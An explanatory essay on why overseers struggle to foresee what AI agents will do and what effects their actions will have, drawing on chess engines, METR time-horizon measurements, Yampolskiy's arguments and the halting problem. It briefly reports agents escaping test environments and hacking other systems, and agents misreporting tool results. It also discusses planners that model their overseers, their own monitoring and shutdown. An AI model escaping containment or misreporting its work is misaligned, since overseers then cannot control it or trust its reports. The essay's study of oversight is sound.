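# Why the effects of AI agents that plan and act in the world are hard to foresee

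## AI agents, their overseers and two kinds of unpredictability

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its actions and using tools without a person directing each step. Most agents in use in 2026 combine a large language model, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue it, with ordinary software that carries out the model's written instructions. They write and test code, search the web, answer customers and buy things. An agent's overseer is the person, team or organisation responsible for its behaviour, and any machines that help them monitor it.

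Overseers often cannot predict what an AI agent will do. Even when they know exactly what it will do, they may not foresee the consequences. The two problems have different causes, and fixing one can leave the other unsolved. For example, a firm that approves every email before its agent sends it knows what the agent will write, but the replies may still surprise it.

### One run, from goal to result

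Suppose the office manager of a small firm asks an agent to find out why last month's invoices do not match the bank statement, and to correct the books. A tool is any connection through which an agent reads from or acts on the world. This agent has three: the accounting program, a read-only view of the bank account and the firm's email.

The model first writes a plan, a sequence of actions chosen for their expected results: export the invoices, export the payments, compare the two lists and correct the entries that differ. It then writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and gives the details, such as all invoices dated November. The surrounding software, called the harness, checks the agent's permissions, runs the export and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Nine invoices turn out to have no matching payment, and seven of them belong to one customer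 who paid them in a lump sum. The first plan didn't allow for lump sums, so the model writes another: match the total, mark the seven as paid and search the email for information about the other two. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes this loop in general terms: infer a next step, use a tool, observe the result and let the observation shape the following step.

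A plan's planning horizon is how far ahead it reaches, in steps or in time. The first plan here reached four steps ahead, but the run might take forty, because each result leads to new steps. At the start, nobody, not even the agent, had a record of the later steps. The agent's actions are therefore partly unpredictable even if it is no cleverer than its overseer, because they depend on results that nobody has seen yet.

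The email search then shows that one customer disputes the bill. The agent could flag the dispute, cancel the invoice or send a reminder, and the instruction "put the books right" does not specify which. If the agent sends a reminder, the customer may pay, or may place the next order with another company.

Zhu and Cai write the system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment, and U the user or institution that delegates authority. Behaviour depends on all four. They cite SWE-agent, a coding agent whose designers gave the model commands and feedback suited to it, as evidence that changing only the interface can change what the same model accomplishes. An overseer may know a model well and still misjudge it after a colleague connects one more tool. Zhu and Cai put people who bear the consequences without having delegated anything, such as the customer with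 the disputed bill, in a separate category.

### Four cases

An AI agent can be unpredictable to its overseer in two ways, and either can occur without the other. The overseer may be unable to predict which actions the agent will take (action unpredictability) or what effects those actions will have, even when the actions are known (effect unpredictability).

A thermostat has neither. It switches the heating on below a set temperature and off above it, and the room warms or cools accordingly.

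A chess engine has only the first kind of unpredictability. An engine on an ordinary laptop beats the best human players, and its developers can predict that it will win. But they generally cannot tell which move it will choose without running it, even though they can read every line of the program. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) makes the same observation about Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its developers did not know what it would decide at each turn, only that it would try to win. Vingean uncertainty is doubt about a more capable agent's next move combined with confidence that it will reach its goal. Some of that confidence comes from the engine's skill, but some comes from chess itself, where every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw and the moves change nothing beyond the board.

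Releasing a species into a new habitat reverses the pattern, because people know what the action is but can't easily predict its effects. In 1935 Australian sugar researchers released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging the crop. The toads did little to the beetles, spread across the north of the continent and poisoned native predators that tried to eat them. The difficulty of predicting this came entirely from the habitat, since there was no clever planner whose moves people failed to follow.

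An agent on the open internet may be unpredictable in the ways that both the chess engine and the toad are. It picks its own steps, and those steps can affect live services and other people's software. Much of the time neither problem arises. An agent that looks up a train time, for example, is about as predictable as a thermostat. But the size of an action is a poor guide to the size of its effects. Zhu and Cai point out that a simulated world that looks boundless may run inside a simulator that its operators can reset, while one short request to a service may affect a live bank or hospital. Both problems occurred together in 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported that December.

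Both kinds of unpredictability come in degrees and depend on how finely one describes the behaviour. The office manager could predict that the agent would compare two lists, but not which commands it would use. Yampolskiy argues for strong limits on prediction, but allows that statistical forecasts of an intelligent system can still do better than chance. An overseer seldom needs to predict every keystroke, but does need to predict anything they would want to stop.

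### What counts as planning

The thermostat and the chess engine differ in more than difficulty, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith offers useful terms for the difference in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He says a system engages in agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carries those plans out. A world model here is an internal picture of how the surroundings work and what the system's actions will cause. The system uses this picture to pick actions whose outcomes rate highly by its objectives.

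Carlsmith sets a deliberately loose standard for what counts as planning. A system must do something close enough to planning that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner. It need not contain an explicit formula for its objective or maximise anything. AlphaZero and MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing systems, meet this standard. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill do not, even though a fire fairly reliably brings about one kind of outcome. A language model that merely writes out a business plan on request does not qualify either, unless it selects its output to promote an objective. In 2021 Carlsmith left open whether a model like GPT-3 planned at all. The invoice agent is easier to classify because it carries out its plan and changes it when a result does not fit.

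A planner has strategic awareness, Carlsmith's second term, if the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Such a planner could predict the effects of resisting being switched off roughly as well as a person could, and would use that knowledge in making its plans. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board.

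AlphaGo can surprise people only with its moves on the board, because its world model covers only the game of Go. An agent whose world model includes its overseer, its own permissions and the software that monitors it can take all of these into account when it plans. Today's language models can discuss such things fluently, but it is harder to establish from what they write whether they use that knowledge when they plan.

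### Wiener and Samuel

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), raised this worry in a 1960 *Science* article called *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Yampolskiy takes his epigraph from Wiener's warning that learning machines "may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". Speed was central to Wiener's case, because people who can in principle understand what a machine is doing may understand it only after the machine has acted. One of his examples was a program that had learned to play checkers well enough to beat the man who wrote it.

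That man was Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, whose rebuttal appeared in *Science* a few months later. Samuel argued that a machine has no will of its own, and that any intentions it seems to show are its programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer set.

Samuel and Wiener were largely answering different questions. Samuel addressed where a machine's goals come from, while Wiener addressed whether anyone can foresee how it will pursue them. A program can follow its author's instructions exactly and still play moves that its author could not have predicted. Samuel's own program did this after adjusting, through practice, how much weight it gave each feature of a position.

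Samuel's side of the argument has also weakened with time. The developers of a language model choose the data and the training method, but they do not write the rules by which the model picks its next step. Training sets billions of numbers that nobody chose one by one. It is therefore a stretch to call everything the model does an intention of the programmer, derived by rules the programmer specified.

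### How well agents plan in late 2026

How much of this matters in practice depends on how good the planners are. The most widely cited measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and treats the time they need as the difficulty of the task. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs, the fitted chance that the agent succeeds is

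P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon: when t equals h, the chance is one half.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, h measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also doesn't measure how far ahead an agent plans. An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The mixed third is awkward for an overseer because the same agent with the same task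 and tools sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. That month Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that by March Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours and the forecast looked much too low. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

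By then the measure was becoming less reliable. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR added a notice to its chart that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. Estimating h requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and the best models were passing nearly everything. Of the 228 tasks in the suite, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. Metavert counts only five tasks in the suite at 16 hours or above.

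Statisticians have since found further problems with the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 AI systems without assuming that multiplying the time humans need for a task by a given factor always adds the same difficulty. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. The trend deserves more trust than any single horizon estimate, because doubling times changed by less than 10%, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

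METR responded by adding new tasks, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes as far longer than the old ones and, in some cases, more open-ended. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported results from the new tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but judgment lagged behind. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

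The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. This was a steep rise in thirteen months, but its work on most projects still fell below the professional's standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and that none met its standard for an employee.

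The AI companies' own records show the same gap between clean tasks and messy ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still chose the research priorities. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are open to dispute, because Naam had to convert scores on a general capability index into hours, and some in-house tasks may have been impossible for anyone. However, an error in the conversion would have to be very large to close the gap.

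Planning by AI systems is therefore superhuman in some domains, such as chess and Go, and below professional level in others, including much ordinary office and freelance work. The boundary is not where a person would expect. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents inside OpenAI succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. A human engineer who was good at the training-run checks would probably be passable at the coding tasks. An overseer who assumes the same of an agent will trust it with tasks it is likely to fail.

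## Why a better planner's moves cannot be foreseen when its success can

An overseer cannot predict exactly what an AI system will do if the system plans better than the overseer does. In chess, for example, a person who could name an engine's next move in every position, before the clock ran out, could play those moves and would then play as well as the engine. That person would not reliably lose to it. People do reliably lose to chess engines, so they cannot always predict the engine's moves.

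The argument holds however the engine works, but it applies only to predictions that cover every move that matters and come early enough to use. It establishes only half of Vingean uncertainty, the doubt about which moves the engine will make. The other half, confidence that the engine will win, comes from its past results and from knowing that it is trying to win.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a system can play chess by predicting a stronger player's judgments. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, they trained neural networks to predict how Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, rates each move. They took positions from 10 million human games, collected about 15 billion of Stockfish's ratings, and had the network play whichever move it predicted Stockfish would rate highest. The largest network did not search ahead, yet it reached a grandmaster-level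 rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the chess server Lichess. Its predictions were imperfect, though, and it was correspondingly weaker than Stockfish. In a tournament among engines it rated 2299, against 2711 for the version of Stockfish it had learned from, a gap at which the weaker player would be expected to score about 9% of the points. Human players show a similar pattern. In an analysis of 35,000 games posted on Lichess, players' moves came steadily closer to Stockfish's standard as their ratings rose from 400 to 2600.

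### Thirty moves and one result

A chess position has about 30 legal moves. A novice who has no idea which one Stockfish will play might give each a chance of 1/30. If Stockfish makes 40 moves in a game, the novice's chance of guessing all of them is (1/30)^40, about 1 in 10^59.

The novice can be far surer of the result. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player who is D points weaker than the opponent can expect to score

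E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as half. According to *Just how good are modern chess computers*, Stockfish 8, the leading engine of 2016, had a rating of 3378, and by then no human had beaten a top engine for almost a decade. For a novice rated 800, D is 2,578 and E is about 1 in 2.8 million. The formula is unreliable at gaps that wide, but the exact number hardly matters.

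The novice could instead play against a lottery. Before each of the opponent's turns, the novice writes down a probability for every move Stockfish might make, and a machine draws one move at random with those probabilities. The novice has the same expectations about the next move for both opponents, but very different expectations about the result. If the novice gave every move an equal chance, the lottery moves its pieces aimlessly, and even a novice should beat it. If the novice favoured moves that looked plausible, the lottery plays something like a novice with lapses, and either side could win. For example, if blunders have a total probability of 5% on each turn, the chance of at least one blunder in 40 moves is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%.

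Someone can be confident about who will win a chess game while being unsure of each move, even though the moves determine the result. This would be a contradiction for a player who could work out every consequence of the rules, but nobody can, so beliefs about the result can contain information that beliefs about single moves leave out. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book on AI risk, explains what this means for surprising moves. When Stockfish makes a move that the novice thought absurd, the novice has probably overlooked something about the position, whereas the same move from the lottery is probably just bad.

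An unpredictable path can lead to a predictable end without any planner. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that one could predict that Garry Kasparov would win a chess game without being able to predict his moves. A reader objected that a pinball also bounces unpredictably and still ends up in the hole. Another reader pointed out that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will finish. The odds of each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to work out who will win unless one also knows what he is trying to do.

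### Vinge's principle

The general rule is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who encountered it when writing fiction, because authors struggle to write characters much cleverer than themselves. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, states that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones if the domain is too complicated for perfect play and they have to predict "without machine aid".

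Tic-tac-toe does not meet the first condition. People can learn to play it perfectly, so a superhuman player could surprise them only by its choice among equally good moves. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, but grants that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code and control it completely.

A reader of the Arbital article questioned the second condition, asking whether a person could predict every move by carrying out Deep Blue's program on paper. This is possible in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and a person working through one position a minute would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its search. The objection therefore makes no difference to someone sitting at the board, but it matters a lot for an overseer, who can use computers to reproduce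 the search.

The principle means that designers must approve an agent without knowing exactly what it will observe, think or do. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, whom Yampolskiy quotes, suggest that a designer might still predict the consequences of running an agent by inspecting its design. Deep Blue's programmers could predict the outcome of its games this way, though not each move, because they had written its search for winning positions themselves. A language model's developers did not write its rules, so they have much less to inspect.

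### Rich domains and uncontainable agents

How much a planner can surprise people depends on the setting. *Rich domain*, an article on the Alignment Forum, calls a domain rich if it has too many possible strategies for people to list and people cannot set firm limits in advance on what someone might achieve in it. Chess on the board meets only the first condition, because the rules are fully known and no sequence of moves gives a player two turns in a row. Yudkowsky's *Logical game* therefore treats chess as a narrow domain if the board and the rules are the whole universe, and as a rich one if two people play it in a room. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some of the ways to win in the room, such as annoying the opponent, bribing the referees, moving a piece while nobody is looking, or sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated.

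Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* uses a looser test, under which a problem is rich if more computing power keeps producing better solutions. Chess passes this test even if only moves on the board count. Some very hard problems fail it because they have one good solution and nothing nearby that points toward it, so a superhuman planner might do no better on them than a person. The looser test identifies where a better planner will find moves that people miss, but overseers should care more about the stricter test, which shows whether those moves can include actions outside the task itself.

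Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if the people watching it cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind or say precisely what it can and cannot do. A chess engine is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but the novice can easily contain it in the wider world, knowing that it will not reach out and tip the board over. Nobody can be as sure about the limits of an agent with a browser, an email account and a code runner.

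An agent can be uncontainable even if it is less competent than people overall. Yudkowsky points out that it may still surprise them if it searches a part of the domain that they find hard to search. Suppose the invoice agent is a worse bookkeeper than the office manager. While the manager tries one way of making the totals agree, the agent might try two hundred. The manager would not foresee some of them, such as changing an exchange rate or the firm's rounding settings, because no bookkeeper would consider them.

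Vingean uncertainty applies only where the agent is the better planner, and in much office and freelance work it is not yet. An agent doing such work can still surprise its overseer, who also cannot count on it to finish the job. This is worse for the overseer than facing a chess engine, whose skill at least makes the result predictable.

Even a superior planner may fail when people respond to it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that large deployments of capable AI create situations without precedent in any data, and that people may change their behaviour because they expect a system to predict it. A trading agent could forecast its rivals better than anyone and still go wrong once they react to its forecasts. Success is easier to foresee in chess than it usually is elsewhere, because chess has fixed rules and a single opponent. Chaos sets a further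 limit, since, as AI Impacts observes, even an arbitrarily intelligent AI cannot predict what chaos prevents people from predicting.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy turned the chess argument into a proof by contradiction about superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system. This contradicts the definition, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

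The proof works if "accurately predict" means getting every decision right, unaided. Yampolskiy included part of this restriction in the title of the 2020 journal version, which refers to the impossibility of accurately predicting *all* actions of a smarter agent. The second step fails under any weaker reading. Someone who can predict nine out of ten of an engine's moves can copy those nine and still lose the game on the tenth. Predicting most of a superintelligence's decisions would not make a person as smart as it is, so there would be no contradiction.

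The proof also doesn't establish how fast prediction gets harder as the gap in ability widens. Yampolskiy proposes measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which is how much an observer's beliefs change on seeing what the agent does. He suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence. The novice at the chessboard is a counterexample. If 30 moves seem equally likely to the novice, seeing the opponent's choice provides log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, of information, whether the opponent is a club player, Stockfish or a random number generator.

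*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* bases its version of the proof on world models. It argues that more intelligent agents have more accurate world models and act on them, so an observer with a less accurate model cannot predict their actions. The essay calls it implausible that a simpler or faster model could make up for the observer's lower accuracy, partly because artificial neural networks already run much faster than human thought. A bigger problem is that the essay treats accuracy as a single quantity. A passenger who barely knows the city has a worse model of it than the driver does, but can still predict that the driver will stop at red lights.

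Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for the stronger conclusion that nobody can have a method for predicting whether a highly intelligent system will act safely. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain how its own deliberation will end before going through it, and that a safety predictor must be simpler than the system it covers. If such a predictor existed, a sufficiently intelligent system could run it on itself and learn the outcome of its deliberation in advance, which contradicts the first assumption.

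Both assumptions are doubtful. An overseer might use a predictor that is larger and slower than the agent, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that an outsider who knew enough about someone's brain could in principle predict what that person will choose for dinner. People can also predict the results of their own deliberation in broad terms. Someone deciding what to cook can be almost certain that they will not decide to commit arson. Safety often depends on broad predictions like this, which can be useful without being certain.

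### What an overseer can still predict

Statistical forecasts of a better planner's moves are still possible. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes a network trained to name the chess engine Stockfish's preferred move directly. On 1,000 ordinary positions, the network named the engine's first choice 56% of the time, against about 3% for blind guessing, and 94% of its moves were among the engine's top ten. This is good accuracy for a single move, but it leaves almost no chance of predicting a whole game. If the errors were independent, the chance of predicting 40 moves in a row would be about 1 in 10 billion.

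The forecasts also got worse in unfamiliar positions. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank, the network matched Stockfish's first choice in only 23% of the starting positions. Part of the drop is harmless, because many opening moves there are about equally good, and 89% of the network's moves were still among the top ten. But on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, it matched the first choice 2% of the time and the top ten 14% of the time. The network had learned the rules well enough to make a legal move on 90% of those boards, so illegal moves account for few of the misses.

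An overseer who has a copy of the agent can do better than a statistical forecast by running the copy. Vinge's principle does not rule this out, because the copy is a machine aid. But it is hard to give the copy the same inputs as the original. A chess engine needs little more than the position and the time on the clock, whereas the invoice agent's next step depends on what the email search returns. The copy would need the same emails in the same order, and it would also have to repeat the random draws by which language models usually pick their words. If the copy has live tools, running it is no longer a prediction, because it actually sends the email. Undecidability also rules out any general method for predicting what programs will do without running them.

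Overseers can sometimes set bounds on what an agent will do, which is easier than predicting its next action. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) calls an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Vinge's principle is a problem for strong predictability, but the office manager doesn't need that if the manager can rule out the harmful decisions. For example, the agent has read-only access to the bank account. As long as the bank's software enforces that limit, the manager can be confident that the agent will not use that connection to pay a stranger, however cleverly it plans.

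Other bounds come from the laws of physics or from predicting only large-scale behaviour. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes in a review of opposing views, suggests using physics to exclude some futures even in a world dominated by AI. Yampolskiy also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Some are so irregular that people can work out their details only by running them step by step, but their large-scale behaviour follows simpler rules that people can compute. Whether agents in the world resemble those automata is an open question. In a rich domain, people may also be confident in a bound that is wrong, because the domain has workings they don't know about.

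### Checking a plan instead of finding it

A common reply is that overseers only need to check the agent's plan, not come up with it, and checking can be much easier. Few people could quickly work out which two numbers multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that they do.

Some chess plans are also easier to check than to find. Suppose an engine finds a forced checkmate in three moves, and assume for simplicity that every position offers 30 moves. Finding the mate by brute force means searching 30^5, or 24.3 million, sequences of five moves, three by the attacker and two by the defender. If the engine supplies its reply to every defence, a checker has to go through only the defender's choices, which give 30^2, or 900, sequences, few enough for a person to work through in an afternoon.

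For a mate in n moves, the checker faces 30^(n−1) sequences, or about 20 trillion when n = 10. Finding the plan is vastly harder than checking it, but the checker can do neither. Long plans that depend on how other people respond are hard to check for the same reason. Checking is even harder with agents because they don't have a complete plan to hand over. The invoice agent could have shown the manager only four steps of a possible forty.

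Checking also fails if the plan relies on facts that the checker does not know. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the 11th century, who would understand a plan to cool a house with river water but could not tell from the design that the air conditioner was better. He calls an agent that can win in this way strongly cognitively uncontainable. The person could still switch the machine on and feel the air get cooler. A trial can therefore replace understanding when a failed trial does little damage, but it is a poor check on a plan to migrate a hospital's only patient database.

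Even ordinary work can be hard to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that long texts and programs often have no single correct answer to compare them with. It also describes agents that misreport what a tool returned, in ways that are plausible and hard to verify. A manager who reads only the agent's account of a bank statement may know nothing about the statement itself.

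Researchers have proposed several ways to make checking easier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists debate, in which two models argue and a person judges which is more convincing, and process-based supervision, which rewards correct steps of reasoning as well as correct answers. Debate also relies on checking being easier than finding, because the judge has to recognise a flaw that another model has pointed out. A person can probably do this for a wrong sum, but success is less likely for the air conditioner, where a judge from the 11th century would have to choose between two arguments about the physics of refrigerants.

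Even a reliable check covers only what the checker thought to look for. Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many paths to any desired state of the world, and that the great majority are unsafe or have bad side effects. Whether that is true of the great majority depends on how one counts paths, and a competent agent does not pick among them at random. Even so, the office manager can confirm in a minute that every invoice now matches a payment, and that check would also pass if the agent had cancelled the disputed bill.

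### Why the goal has to be right

*Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend who lives in the city. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but is sure of arriving, and would be just as sure if the friend lived in a different district and took a different route. The visitor can predict the arrival without knowing the route, as long as the friend wants to reach the airport, drives well enough and knows the way.

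Now suppose the city has two airports and the friend has misheard which one the visitor needs. The visitor still cannot predict the turns, and is now also wrong about where the drive will end. The friend's skill does not help, since it only gets them to the wrong airport sooner.

Uncertainty about an agent's goal limits how confident an overseer can be of getting the intended result. Let g be the probability that the agent has the goal the overseer meant, and s the probability that it achieves whatever goal it has. If the intended result never comes about by accident, its probability is g × s. With g at 90%, an agent that succeeds half the time produces the intended result 45% of the time, and one that succeeds 99% of the time produces it 89% of the time. More skill cannot raise that above 90%. Meanwhile, the chance that the agent fully achieves something nobody asked for rises from 5% to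 almost 10%. A weak agent with the wrong goal often fails, which gives its overseer a chance to notice.

Small errors in the goal may also matter more as the agent improves. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* bases this claim on a theoretical result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about proxies, which are objectives that leave out some of what people value. Under certain assumptions, pushing a fixed proxy far enough eventually does more harm than good. Suppose, for example, that an agent that pushes its proxy to level x produces real value of 10x − x². A weak agent that can reach only level 3 produces 21. Value peaks at 25 at level 5, so a more capable agent that continues to level 10 produces nothing, and one that reaches level 12 produces −24. Real goals need not follow such a curve, but an overseer who has seen only the rising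 part cannot tell whether value will later fall.

So the overseer needs to know the agent's goal, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this is no easier than predicting what the agent will do. If a goal is only a summary of how a system behaves, the overseer has to know the behaviour first. If the system acquires its goal in training, the overseer may not be able to tell from the training what that goal is. They imagine a robot that learns to find the red square in a maze. Given red paint, it might start painting the ground, because it had learned to seek red floors. Goals built in directly by engineers would solve the problem, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call these "a technological fantasy" for the kinds of system now in prospect.

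The argument proves less than intended, because knowing a goal roughly can be easier than predicting actions. The visitor learned where the friend was heading by asking, and had good reason to believe the answer. But the argument does show that the comforting half of Vingean uncertainty, being able to foresee the outcome, depends on knowing the agent's goal. People know Stockfish's goal because they wrote it into the program, but they have to infer a trained agent's goal, often from the same behaviour they were hoping to predict.

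*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes to avoid having to infer a system's goals by splitting the system in two. A trained predictor would only answer questions and would have no stake in the consequences of its answers, while ordinary code that people can audit would hold the goals and take the actions. The goals would then be written down, as Stockfish's are, instead of hidden in learned numbers. The paper leaves for later work the design of a full agent with tools, the kind of system that most needs this approach.

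## What code, tests and past behaviour reveal in advance

Before releasing an agent, an overseer can read its code, study its past behaviour, or run it many times in a test environment and count the failures. Code can be used to prove how a program will behave, though mostly when the program is simple enough to analyse. Good past behaviour is evidence of good future behaviour only while conditions stay similar. Tests put an upper bound on how often a failure is likely to happen, but one that happens once in 20,000 runs will probably not show up in a test of 1,000.

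### Reading the code

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever, a task known as the halting problem. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used Turing's result in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021) to argue that no program can reliably contain a superintelligence.

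No checker can always work out in finite time, for every program and input, whether running them will harm people. If one could, it would also solve the halting problem. For any program T and input I, one could write a new program that runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful. The new program would do harm if and only if T stops, so checking it for harm would reveal whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every T and I.

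A perfect checker would have to settle every conjecture like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Suppose an agent searches for numbers that satisfy the equation and empties the firm's bank account if it finds some. The agent is harmless because the theorem is true, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it.

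The argument rules out only a checker that covers all programs, always reaches a verdict and is never wrong. A cautious checker could approve the programs it can prove harmless and block the rest. It would block some harmless programs, including the Fermat agent until the theorem was proved, but it would not let a harmful one through. People can also write a program so that its behaviour is easy to prove, or find a proof for a particular program even though no method works for all of them.

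Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard containment is, but the example also shows that particular cases can be settled without a general method. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of a given size. Identifying busy beavers is undecidable, which means that no method works for every size. In 2016 the best known program with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others seemed to run forever, although nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining cases and proved that the best known program was the busy beaver. The problem gets harder very quickly as programs grow. The best known six-state program in 2016 ran for more than 10^36,534 steps.

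Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that this will not help with a superintelligence, which would run programs in a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as its input. Their point about input is stronger than their point about language, because programmers can write a provably safe program in a general-purpose language. Whether an email does harm depends on its reader, whom the code does not describe, but their proof treats harm as an explicit instruction in the program. It is also much harder to prove things about a language model's learned numbers than about ordinary code.

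Yampolskiy defends focusing on the worst case, as cryptographers do, because people who could control a self-improving superintelligence could also control simpler systems. But a proof that people cannot control such a superintelligence would not show that they cannot control a simpler system like the invoice agent. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident, for practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt that such confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

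### Predicting from past behaviour

An overseer who can prove little from an agent's code may still have a long record of what the agent has done. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* works out what such a record can establish under fairly generous assumptions. It assumes that the agent has a model of causes and effects in the world and chooses the decision with the best expected outcome according to that model. The overseer has seen the results of every available decision and how good each outcome was by the agent's own standard. The agent is also "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the results of each decision match what happens in the setting where the overseer observed it. The overseer does not know what the agent believes about other settings.

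The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Among its usual patients, 40% recover with A and 60% with B, so it prefers B. Blood pressure also matters, and 40% of patients are at a target level. The share of all patients who are at that level and recover is 20% with A and 40% with B.

Suppose the hospital now gives everyone a second drug that brings blood pressure to the target level. Nothing changes for the 40% who were already there. The AI has no data on what happens when a drug changes the blood pressure of the other 60%, so it might predict that all of them would recover or that none would. It may expect A to cure between 20% and 80% of patients, and B between 40% and 100%. On these estimates, B could be up to 80 percentage points better than A or up to 40 points worse, so the overseer cannot rule out either treatment. The paper gives two world models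 that fit the record perfectly but lead to opposite choices: in one, B cures 80% and A 20%, and in the other, B cures 40% and A 80%.

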